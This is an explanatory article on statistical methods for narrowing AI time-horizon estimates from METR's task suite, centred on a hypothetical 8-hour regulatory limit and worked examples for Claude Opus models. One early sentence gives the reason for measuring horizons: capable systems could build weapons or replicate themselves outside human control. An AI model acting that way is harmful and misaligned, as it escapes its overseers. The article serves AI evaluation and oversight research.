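# Using earlier model versions and capability trends to narrow an AI system's measured time horizon

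## How a time horizon is measured and why its interval is wide

A time horizon measures an AI system's ability in human working time. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, at which the system succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit research organisation, developed the measure and has published horizons for many leading language models since March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, reports a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months.

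The hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person with little background in the project, such as a new hire or an outside contractor. An 8-hour horizon does not mean, as the name might suggest, that a system can run unattended for 8 hours. METR's page of running estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that systems usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

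Time horizon estimates also have wide error bars. For a typical model, the 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to about double it, so a regulator restricting systems above some horizon would repeatedly face systems that could be on either side of the threshold. The regulator could do more testing or use evidence from outside the test, such as the results of the model's earlier versions, the computing power used to train it, or the steady rise in frontier models' horizons. Using outside evidence is cheaper, but it means classifying a system partly by other systems' results.

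### Why a rule might set a limit

Kwa and colleagues gave dangerous capabilities as a reason to measure time horizons. They wrote that a sufficiently capable system could carry out highly complex projects on its own, including developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and replicating itself outside human control. Such projects take people a long time, so a limit on the horizon would be a rough limit on the length of project that an unrestricted system could complete. Legislators can also understand a figure in hours more easily than a benchmark score.

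The proxy is loose, though. One of the 2025 paper's main authors later wrote for METR that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of internal research tasks of two to four hours and 35% of those of four to eight hours. These figures roughly suggest a 50% horizon of little more than two hours on this work, well below what METR measured on its own tasks for models released months earlier. A statute that sets a limit in hours would therefore also have to specify the tasks.

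It remains unconfirmed whether any law in force sets a limit on time horizons. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 requirements for independent audits were slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and wrangling in Congress, while METR's access to models still depended on company policy. The passage mentions no horizon limit, but the article is about the mood among safety researchers and does not survey statutes. The 8-hour limit in the worked examples is hypothetical.

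### From task results to a horizon

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, state the definition exactly. Take a population of tasks, each with a human time *t*, and let *p(t)* be the probability that the system succeeds on a task of length *t* drawn from that population. If *p(t)* falls steadily as *t* grows, the horizon at success probability *q* is the length at which the curve crosses *q*:

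$$\mathrm{th}_q = p^{-1}(q)$$

The population of tasks is part of this definition. With a different population the same system has a different horizon.

METR uses a suite of about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to stand in for the population. The tasks take humans from about a second to 30 hours and fall into about 80 families of one to 20 fairly similar tasks. Professionals make timed attempts at most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without usable times (29% of them, according to Nguyen and Fithian), METR uses an expert's estimate. The AI system then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. The number of attempts is typically eight according to METR's March 2026 account of the statistical model, but six according to the page it keeps updated.

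Next METR fits a curve of success against the logarithm of task length:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the human time of the task, and *h* and *β* are two numbers that the fit has to find for each system. When *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and the success rate is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls away on longer tasks. METR picks the pair that makes the observed passes and fails most probable, after weighting each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so that a family of 16 near-duplicates counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

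$$\mathrm{th}_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{th}_{80\%} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With *β* = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that in practice it was between a quarter and a sixth, which corresponds to slopes between 1 and about 0.77. With slopes this gentle, a system's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at its horizon or at a legal limit. For example, a system with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and an illustrative slope of 0.8 should complete about 79% of one-hour tasks and about 42% of 8-hour tasks.

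METR calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means resampling its own data. In each round, a program draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others drop out. It draws tasks within each family, and attempts within each task, in the same way. It then recomputes the weights, refits the curve and records the horizon. The interval covers the middle 95% of the horizons recorded over thousands of rounds (Kwa and colleagues ran 10,000).

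METR calculates each model's time horizon and interval separately. The likelihood splits into one piece per model, and METR runs the bootstrap one model at a time. Release dates appear only on the horizontal axis of the published chart and play no part in the fit, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. So when a company releases a new version of a model that METR has already measured, the new version's estimate and interval are the same as if the earlier version had never existed.

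### Where the width comes from

Most of the interval's width comes from the choice of tasks. In its March account, METR describes the task distribution as the most important source of uncertainty, often contributing a factor of two in both directions. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for an AI system, and only 80 task families cover lengths from one second to 30 hours. A few unusually easy or hard tasks near a system's horizon can therefore shift the estimate substantially.

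Extra attempts at the same tasks narrow the interval much less than one might expect, because later attempts mostly repeat the first result. According to METR's running page, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found unanimous results in 83% of all sets of repeated attempts, whereas a statistical model with independent attempts would predict about 60%.

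The interval mainly describes how far the estimate might have moved if METR had built a different set of tasks of the same general sort. A comparison that METR made for another purpose supports this. When it moved to new testing software in January 2026, METR ran three models through its enlarged task suite on both the old and the new system. The horizon of o3 was 116 minutes on one system and 119 on the other, and that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 56 and 57. These differences are small compared with the interval for o3 in the second run, which was 73 to 201 minutes. The two systems agreed less well on the smaller, older suite, where the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 122 minutes on one and 164 on the other. A regulator who defined the horizon by the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite could claim a much narrower interval, but the resulting limit would apply only to those tasks.

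Long tasks are the scarcest, and they matter most for a limit of several hours. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. Even so, the additions narrowed the interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729 minutes. This improvement came from new evidence about the system itself, and any gain from using earlier versions and capability trends has to be compared with it.

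The interval also leaves out substantial error in the task lengths, because the bootstrap treats every length as exact. METR's March analysis estimated that 80% of experts' guesses at how long tasks take humans fall within a factor of four of the true time. A regulator who treats the published interval as the whole uncertainty will be overconfident, even before using earlier models or trends to narrow it.

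### An 8-hour limit and Claude Opus 4.5

In METR's January 2026 table, Claude Opus 4 has a horizon of 101 minutes, with a 95% interval from 58 to 170 minutes. Its successor Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Both estimates predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Suppose a rule restricts any system whose horizon reaches 8 hours (480 minutes), and Opus 4.5 is the system under test. Its estimate is below the limit, but the upper end of its 95% interval is well above it. Horizons grow by multiplication, so it is convenient to measure the gaps between them in doublings. The interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which is 2.10 doublings. A 95% interval of a normal distribution spans 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is 2.10 / 3.92, or about 0.54 doublings. The limit is 0.58 doublings above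 the estimate, just over one standard error.

The normal curve is an approximation. METR's interval extends further above the estimate (1.19 doublings) than below it (0.91), whereas a symmetric curve around 320 minutes gives an interval of roughly 155 to 665 minutes. The normal curve therefore somewhat understates the upper tail, which is the relevant one for a limit above the estimate.

Intervals are still wide for later models. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That estimate would be above the same limit, but the interval would extend below it. Lee also quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,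 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks. More long tasks should narrow intervals around 8 hours, as they did in January, but open-ended tasks also change the population of tasks that the horizon describes.

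### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics has a standard way to combine test results with outside evidence. The prior is a probability distribution for the horizon, set before using the new test results. The likelihood is the probability of the observed results under each possible horizon, and it represents only the new test's evidence. Multiplying the two at every possible horizon, then rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior, which is the updated distribution for the horizon.

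With normal distributions on the scale of doublings, the multiplication reduces to a weighted average. Let the prior have mean *m* and standard deviation *τ*, and let the test give an estimate *x* with standard error *s*. The weight of each is its precision, one over the square of its spread:

$$\text{posterior mean} = \frac{m/\tau^2 + x/s^2}{1/\tau^2 + 1/s^2}, \qquad \text{posterior s.d.} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\tau^2 + 1/s^2}}$$

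Suppose, as an invented example, that a regulator's best guess for Opus 4.5 before the test was 240 minutes, with a standard deviation of 0.54 doublings, the same as the test's. This prior and the test result then get equal weight, so the posterior centre is 277 minutes, halfway between 240 and the test's 320 on the doubling scale. The standard deviation falls from 0.54 to 0.38 doublings. If the regulator is less sure and doubles the prior's standard deviation to 1.08, the prior's precision drops to a quarter of the test's, and the prior gets a fifth of the total weight.

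| Prior centre | Prior s.d. (doublings) | Posterior centre | 95% interval | Chance of 8 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 320 min | 155–665 min | 14% |
| 4 hours | 0.54 | 277 min | 165–465 min | 2% |
| 4 hours | 1.08 | 302 min | 157–582 min | 8% |
| 12 hours | 0.54 | 480 min | 286–806 min | 50% |

The test results are the same in every row. With a confident prior at 4 hours, the whole interval falls below the limit and the system looks safely under it. With an equally confident prior at 12 hours, the system is as likely as not to be over the limit. The intervals in the second and last rows are equally wide in doublings, although the 4-hour guess differs from the test result by less than half a doubling and the 12-hour guess by more than a full one. In this simple model, the posterior width depends only on the precisions of the prior and the test, so disagreement between them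 doesn't widen the interval. A narrow posterior therefore doesn't show that the prior was good, and the reliability of the result depends on where the prior came from.

Borrowing means letting results from other models or versions affect the estimate for the model under test. A regulator could borrow three things. The most modest is information about the tasks and the shape of the success curve. Dozens of models have attempted the same suite, and their combined results show which tasks are harder than their human times suggest and how steeply success usually falls with task length. The second is the predecessor's horizon, here the 101 minutes of Opus 4, together with an assumption about how much one version usually gains on the last. The third is the trend, which is the furthest removed from the system itself. A regulator could use it to predict a horizon from the release date, training compute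 or scores on other benchmarks, and could record that prediction before the system attempted any tasks.

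## Sharing task difficulties and curve shapes across models

METR fits each system separately, so it estimates both a system's horizon and its slope from that system's passes and fails alone. A regulator can instead use all the systems' results to estimate the task difficulties and the shape of the success curve, without pulling the tested system's horizon towards its predecessor's or towards the trend. Even this mildest form of borrowing can move a horizon by several hours.

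### Shrinkage

Statisticians usually pool with a two-level model. Take the slope of the success curve as the quantity to pool. At the lower level, the test of system *j* gives an estimate *x<sub>j</sub>* of its true slope *β<sub>j</sub>*, with standard error *s*. At the upper level, the true slopes vary between systems around a mean *μ*, with standard deviation *τ*:

$$x_j \mid \beta_j \sim N(\beta_j,\, s^2), \qquad \beta_j \sim N(\mu,\, \tau^2)$$

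The upper level acts as a prior for each slope, so the weighted average from the previous section applies. Rearranging it gives

$$\text{posterior mean of } \beta_j = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(x_j-\mu)$$

The fraction is the share of an estimate's original distance from the group mean that remains after adjustment. If the test is noisy or the systems are truly alike, the estimate moves most of the way to the mean. Statisticians call this movement shrinkage.

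In the earlier example the regulator had to choose the prior, but here it can be estimated from the group of systems. The estimates vary across systems because of both real differences and test noise, so their variance is about *τ*² + *s*². Subtracting *s*² leaves an estimate of *τ*².

Suppose, with invented figures, that slope estimates average 0.85 across systems, with a standard deviation of 0.17, and that each has a standard error of 0.15. Then *τ*², the estimated variance of the true slopes, is 0.17² − 0.15² = 0.0064, and each estimate keeps 22% of its distance from the mean. A system with an estimated slope of 0.60 is therefore adjusted to about 0.80. If it completes 79% of one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon drops from 9.3 hours to 5.3 hours, because a steeper curve through the same point reaches 50% at a shorter task length. This adjustment moves the system from above an 8-hour limit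 to below it, even though the calculation uses only other systems' slopes and not their horizons.

If *τ* is zero, every system gets the same slope. If *τ* is very large, each system's slope is effectively estimated on its own, as in METR's separate fits. Values in between give partial pooling.

Shrinkage is mild only if the prior treats all systems alike. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) simulates a case where it does not. The simulation compared two models on three sets of questions, where model B was truly better on the smallest set and equal on the others. A bootstrap interval for the difference in average scores included zero, while a two-level Bayesian fit excluded zero and correctly favoured B. The Bayesian fit excluded zero because its prior put model A's accuracy at 50%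 and model B's at 52.5%, each with the weight of about 4,000 questions. With the 50% prior for both, the interval for A minus B would run from about −0.010 to 0.008 and include zero again.

### Item response models

A pooled slope takes a single number from the group. Item response models, which come from educational testing, also use the group's results on each task. They estimate every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, so a student's result depends less on whether the exam happened to be hard. For system *j* and task *i*, with *σ* the same S-shaped function as before,

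$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big), \qquad b_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \log t_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0,\omega^2)$$

Here *θ<sub>j</sub>* is the system's ability, *b<sub>i</sub>* is the task's difficulty, and *a<sub>i</sub>* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. Difficulty is centred on the logarithm of the human time *t<sub>i</sub>*, and *ε<sub>i</sub>* allows a task to be harder or easier than its length suggests. METR's curve has no such term, so it treats all tasks of one length as equally hard. The 50% horizon is the length at which average difficulty equals ability:

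$$\log h_j = \frac{\theta_j - \gamma_0}{\gamma_1}$$

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model of this kind to METR's enlarged suite, using the passes and fails, the human times (which Moss treated as exact) and the systems' release dates. Moss estimated abilities, difficulties and discriminations, which give a horizon at any success rate, and also how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times longer.

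This model goes beyond the mildest borrowing because it also uses release dates. Moss centred each system's ability on a time trend, which pulls the system's horizon towards what its release date predicts, and tried four shapes for that trend. A regulator who wanted to pool only task information would have to replace the trend with one wide prior for all abilities. The regulator would also need to choose the priors more carefully. Moss let AI coding tools choose them and did not check how much the results depended on them, which is reasonable for a blog post but would be hard to defend in a dispute over a classification.

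In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) left both dates and human times out of the joint fit. They used a table of systems against tasks, covering METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, with results in 51% of the cells. They counted a system as succeeding on a METR task if it passed at least half of its attempts. This probably loses little information, since a system's repeated attempts at a task usually all pass or all fail. After estimating abilities and difficulties, they fitted a line predicting log human time from difficulty on METR's tasks. Difficulty explained 81% of the variance, and each extra unit of difficulty was associated with multiplying human time by 2.26. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, 92.3% of the predicted times were within a factor of two of the recorded human times.

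BRIDGE's horizons are much shorter than METR's, though. BRIDGE ranks Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, and the best system in its data has a horizon of roughly two hours, whereas METR's January table gives Opus 4.5 320 minutes. The other benchmarks and different testing software could explain some of this gap. The direction of the regression is another likely cause. BRIDGE predicts time from difficulty, which pulls every prediction towards the average task length. Moss's model avoids this by predicting difficulty from time and then inverting the line. With 81% of the variance explained, the slope of BRIDGE's line is 0.81 times that of the inverted line. A system five doublings above the average task length on the inverted line would be about four doublings above it on BRIDGE's, and so have about half the horizon. A regulator would therefore have to specify the direction of the regression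 along with the tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian pooled a different feature, the relationship between human time and difficulty, by replacing the straight line with one flexible curve for all systems. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their two models scored better on average than a straight line with a common slope on all 12 of their measures of prediction for unseen tasks. METR had earlier fitted a flexible curve to each system separately and found no improvement, which Nguyen and Fithian think was probably due to the separate fitting. Their models improved predictions mostly for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The fits are nearly the same for the strongest systems, so this kind of pooling would change little at an 8-hour limit.

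### One slope for every system

METR's March 2026 analysis tested whether each system needs its own slope. For each system and task family, METR refitted the curve without that system's attempts on that family, predicted the missing results, and measured the error. Leaving out whole families keeps results on near-duplicate tasks from making the predictions look more accurate than they are. Of the curves METR tried, a logistic curve with one slope shared by all systems predicted best, by both squared error and likelihood.

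METR settled on a single slope after trying shrinkage, which pulls each system's slope towards the average. Predictions kept improving as the pull grew stronger, so in the two-level model, the best value of *τ* for predicting new tasks was close to zero. Slopes probably do differ a little between systems, but 228 tasks are too few to estimate the differences well enough to improve predictions. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with their own measures, and the common slope did better on 11 of the 12.

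A common slope makes every system's 80% horizon the same fraction of its 50% horizon, about 18% for a slope of 0.8. This is a drawback if a rule uses 80% horizons, because we could no longer use them to distinguish a system that is unusually reliable on short tasks from one that is unusually erratic.

Until 3 March 2026, a different, unintended prior pulled the slopes in METR's published fits towards zero. The fitting code subtracted a penalty proportional to the square of each slope, which is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero. A slope of zero is implausible because it would mean that task length has no effect on success. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong systems, whose horizons are near the end of the suite, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task, so their horizons were too high. Weak systems' horizons tended to be too low. METR removed the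 penalty in its March 2026 correction, which lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Choosing a common slope matters even more than correcting that mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours with its own slope, and METR's figures imply about 8 hours 20 minutes with the common slope. The difference is half a doubling, nearly as large as the standard error in the Opus 4.5 example. There is good reason to prefer the lower figure. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its separately fitted horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better results lowered the horizon because a few failures on trivial tasks had flattened the original curve. Those failures have much less influence with a common slope.

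### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were too high by about a factor of ten. METR gave Opus 4.5, apparently the newest system in the original post, an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty and about 5 minutes for tasks drawn at random.

The gap between 110 and 5 arises because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose a system completes a typical task of some length 80% of the time, and its slope is 1. Its success rate falls to 46% on a task as hard as a typical one 4.7 times longer, but rises only to 95% on a task that is easier by the same factor. If the three kinds of task are equally common, the average success rate is 74%. The hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it, so the system averages 80% only on shorter tasks. At a 50% success rate, the two effects cancel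 and the two definitions agree.

METR's researchers and Moss agreed that a time horizon should be based on random tasks, since a user or a regulator can't choose tasks of average difficulty. Moss had claimed that METR's figure describes typical tasks. METR's researchers replied that their curve is fitted to all tasks of each length, hard and easy, so its shallow slope already reflects the variation in difficulty. Moss withdrew the claim, but doubted that a method could give the figure for random tasks without explicitly averaging over difficulty.

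Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR and wrote its March analysis, had built his own Bayesian model. It also averages over random tasks, but its 80% horizons for recent leading systems were about twice METR's. He suspected that his results differed from Moss's because of how the two models handle human completion times. If an expert guesses that a two-hour task takes eight hours, the task will look surprisingly easy for its length, and Moss's model treats this as variation in difficulty. Barry treated tasks with guessed times separately and defined the horizon by tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

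METR's noise estimates allow a rough check of this explanation. Moss's factor of 4.7 corresponds to a variance of 2.4 in natural logarithms. METR estimates a noise variance of 1.1 for guessed times and 0.6 for times from a single successful attempt. If this noise adds to the real variation, it accounts for nearly half of Moss's figure on tasks with guessed times and about a quarter on tasks that one person completed. Most tasks in the suite have times from human attempts, so noise probably explains only part of the disagreement. Moss thought that the public data were too limited to settle the question and that 80% estimates largely reflect the priors.

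A joint fit can include this noise instead of treating the times as exact. *Think Fast* (2026) measures horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, and it used an AI model to estimate how long many of its tasks take humans. It compared 1,075 of these estimates with real times, fitted a distribution for the real time given the estimate, and carried the resulting uncertainty through to the horizons.

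Noise in task times also affects 50% horizons. METR added artificial noise to its task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, although METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that the procedure is suitable when recorded times scatter around the true ones, but overcorrects when true times scatter around the recorded ones, as they might when experts estimate them. The artificial noise produces the same rising curve in both cases. When models share a common slope, the correction is much smaller, from about 8 hours 20 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes, but it still moves Opus 4.6 below an 8-hour limit.

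### Errors that all versions share

Pooling works best when the errors in different estimates are independent. Versions of a model tested on one suite do not satisfy this condition. If the suite's long tasks happen to be easier for AI systems than most tasks of that length, every version's horizon will be too high. Let *u* be the error that all versions share and *e<sub>v</sub>* the error particular to version *v*, and let *ρ* be the shared fraction of the variance:

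$$x_v = \log_2 h_v + u + e_v, \qquad \mathrm{var}(u) = \rho s^2, \qquad \mathrm{var}(e_v) = (1-\rho)s^2$$

Averaging *n* versions reduces only the particular errors, while subtracting one version from another removes only the shared error:

$$\text{s.e. of average} = s\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}, \qquad \text{s.e. of difference} = s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

The table uses the standard error of 0.54 doublings from the Opus 4.5 example and assumes that 70% of the variance is shared. The average is for five versions with the same true horizon.

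| Standard error, in doublings | Independent errors | 70% of variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Average of five versions | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Difference between two versions | 0.76 | 0.42 |

A regulator who wrongly treated the five results as independent would report an interval about half as wide as it should be. Even with an unlimited number of versions, the standard error would not fall below 0.45. But comparisons between versions are more precise than you would expect from their separate intervals, so the same suite can give a fairly good estimate of how much a new version has improved even if its horizon in hours remains uncertain.

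An item response model has the same problem. Even if the pooled results revealed exactly how hard every task is, and therefore exactly how able each system is, the regulator would still have to convert ability into hours using a line through the same 228 tasks. An error in this line at a given length moves all the horizons near that length in the same direction. Pooling task difficulties therefore helps more with comparing systems than with placing any one system relative to a limit in hours.

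Nguyen used METR's public run data, as did Fithian and Zhao, but they do not report how much of the error is shared across systems. METR's intervals don't provide the figure either, because METR resamples the tasks separately for each system. An analyst could estimate it from the public data by drawing the same task families for every system in each bootstrap round, recording all the horizons, and calculating how strongly they are correlated.

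In the meantime, Moss's results suggest a rough size. A factor of 4.7 is 2.2 doublings, and the suite has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. If those tasks were independent, the average difficulty at that length would have a standard error of 2.2/√31, or 0.40 doublings. An error of that size would account for a little over half of the variance in the Opus 4.5 example. Fitting a line through the whole suite would make the error smaller than using these 31 tasks alone, while similarities within task families would make it larger. The assumed 70% is therefore plausible but not established.

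The shared fraction must also differ between pairs of systems. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) separates difficulty that is the same for every model, which cancels out when models are compared on the same tasks, from difficulty that varies by model, which does not. In METR's data, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts on four public machine-learning research tasks, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, whereas most systems' horizons change by 5 to 10%. Even consecutive versions from one company can therefore have substantial errors that they don't share.

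Another source of error is the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy and colleagues analyzed 22 agent benchmarks and found that where few scaffolds had been tried, even unlimited extra tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a regulator tests every version in one scaffold, any general advantage or handicap from that scaffold becomes part of the shared error, and adding tasks or versions will not reveal it.

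### Linking an old suite to a new one

Test suites have to change as systems outgrow them, and pooling across the change requires a link. Abilities and difficulties enter the item response model only through their difference, so adding any constant *d* to all of them leaves every predicted result unchanged:

$$\sigma\big(a_i[(\theta_j+d)-(b_i+d)]\big) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j-b_i)\big)$$

If older systems attempted only the old tasks and newer systems only the new ones, the results alone couldn't show whether the newer systems are stronger or the new tasks are easier. Adding the same constant to every new system's ability and every new task's difficulty would fit the results equally well. Overlap between the groups resolves this, because systems that attempt both suites place the new tasks on the old scale, and tasks kept from the old suite do the same for the new systems. Hardy and colleagues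 warn that a model with priors will still produce an answer when the groups are disconnected, but that the answer contains no evidence about the gap between them.

Human times provide a second link between the suites, because they place every task on a scale of hours. This link depends on the times being of the same quality in both suites. If more of the new suite's times are experts' guesses, and those guesses tend to be too long, all new systems will appear stronger than they are.

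Zhao counted 155 tasks and 1,707 runs shared by METR's two public data releases, which cover the original suite of 170 tasks and the enlarged suite of 228. BRIDGE connects its five benchmarks through the systems that attempted more than one of them. The number of common systems matters because error in the link between suites carries over to every later estimate. For example, suppose three systems attempt both suites, and the differences between their old and new horizons have a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings. The link then has a standard error of 0.23 doublings, and testing more new systems on the new suite alone won't reduce it.

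Overlap is hardest to obtain on the longest tasks, where it is most needed for setting a limit of several hours. Older systems fail nearly all of these tasks, and when every system fails a task, the results show that it is hard but not how hard. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of their Cybench analysis for this reason. Nguyen and Fithian add that the nearly straight relationship between log human time and difficulty may not continue beyond 30 hours, where the suite ends. Estimates for the first systems near a new limit will therefore depend heavily on human times, even if the regulator includes many older systems in the fit.

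## Borrowing from the previous version of the same model

A regulator can use a predecessor's results in a joint fit to learn about the tasks without constraining the new version's horizon. To get a much narrower interval in hours, the regulator would also have to treat the predecessor's horizon as evidence about its successor's. METR estimated horizons of 101 minutes for Opus 4 and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, a difference of 1.66 doublings, with standard errors of about 0.40 and 0.54 doublings respectively.

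The new version is a different system, so the old result has to count for less than a second test of the same system would, but it is hard to decide how much less. Statisticians face the same problem when they reuse historical data, such as the control group of an earlier clinical trial. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, credit Ibrahim and Chen with the power prior (2000), Hobbs and colleagues with the commensurate prior (2011), and Schmidli and colleagues with the robust mixture (2014).

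### Three ways to discount an old result

A power prior raises the likelihood of the old results to a fixed exponent *a* between 0 and 1:

$$p(\theta \mid D, D_0) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\; p(D_0 \mid \theta)^{a}\; p_0(\theta)$$

Here *θ* is the new version's horizon on the doubling scale, *D* and *D*<sub>0</sub> are the new and old test results, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is a vague prior from before either test. An exponent of 1 pools the results as if one system had produced them all, and an exponent of 0 discards the old ones. With normal distributions, the exponent *a* divides the old result's variance by *a*, so *a* = 0.25 doubles Opus 4's standard error from 0.40 to 0.80. The posterior for Opus 4.5 then centres on 223 minutes, with an interval from 121 to 410 minutes, entirely below an 8-hour limit. With an exponent of 1, the interval would run from 98 to 235 minutes and exclude the new test's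 own estimate of 320 minutes.

The regulator fixes the exponent in advance, so the weights don't change when the old and new results conflict. The estimate therefore moves towards the old result by a fixed fraction of the gap between them, however large that gap is.

A commensurate prior instead estimates how far versions differ:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} \mid \theta_{\text{old}} \sim N(\theta_{\text{old}},\, \tau^2), \qquad \hat\tau^2 = \max(0,\; d^2 - s_0^2 - s^2)$$

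Here *d* is the gap between the two test results, and *s*<sub>0</sub> and *s* are their standard errors. As with the pooled slopes, the estimate of *τ* subtracts the test noise. For the two Opus models, *τ* is 1.52 doublings. The older model's result then has little weight, and the estimated time horizon of Opus 4.5 falls only from 320 to 283 minutes. A wider gap would reduce that weight further.

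This method is weakest when two results happen to agree. If they are within 0.67 doublings of each other, noise can explain the whole gap, so the method estimates *τ* as zero and pools the two versions completely. The standard error then drops from 0.54 to 0.32 because of a single agreement that may be luck. A full Bayesian version reduces this effect by averaging over possible values of *τ*, but with only one pair of versions, its estimate depends heavily on the prior for *τ*.

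A regulator would do better to estimate *τ* from many past pairs of versions, although this takes a lot of data. Suppose the true *τ* is 0.5 doublings and each test has a standard error of 0.54 doublings. If the errors are independent, the regulator would need about 90 pairs before the estimate of *τ*² was twice its standard error. If the versions in each pair share 70% of their error variance, the differences between them are measured more precisely and about 23 pairs are enough.

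Zou and Liu tested a close relative of the commensurate prior on small regressions, using language models' guesses of the coefficients as prior centres. Estimating the prior's spread from the data, instead of fixing it at one, cut the harm from a wrong centre to a quarter. The classical guarantee that this method beats using no prior applies when at least five quantities are estimated together, so it doesn't cover a regulator estimating a single horizon.

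A robust mixture combines a confident prior with a vague one, both centred here on the predecessor's horizon *m*:

$$p(\theta) = w\,N(m, \tau_1^2) + (1-w)\,N(m, \tau_2^2), \qquad w' = \frac{w f_1(x)}{w f_1(x) + (1-w) f_2(x)}$$

The weight *w* is the regulator's initial confidence that the versions are similar. After the test, it becomes *w*′ = *w* *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) / [*w* *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + (1 − *w*) *f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*)], where *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) and *f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) are the probability densities that the confident and vague components gave to the observed result *x*. For example, the two components might start with equal weights. The confident one has a standard deviation of 0.64 doublings (Opus 4's test error plus a typical change of 0.5), and the vague one has a standard deviation of 3. If the results differ by half a doubling, the confident component ends up with 76% of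 the weight. It ends up with 37% at the actual gap of 1.66 doublings and 1% at a gap of 3, where the predecessor's result hardly affects the estimate.

At the actual gap, the mixture's posterior has a standard deviation of 0.58 doublings, slightly more than the 0.54 from the test alone. The extra width is sensible because the regulator has two conflicting pieces of evidence and can't be sure the old one is relevant. A power prior would give a narrower interval from the same results.

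### A random walk over releases

A model line usually has several earlier versions. A random walk uses all of them by assuming that each version's horizon equals the last one's plus a random change with standard deviation *q*:

$$\theta_v = \theta_{v-1} + \eta_v, \qquad \eta_v \sim N(0, q^2)$$

The estimate then updates at each release by moving part of the way towards the new result *x<sub>v</sub>*:

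$$\hat\theta_v = \hat\theta_{v-1} + K\,(x_v - \hat\theta_{v-1}), \qquad K = \frac{M}{M + s^2}$$

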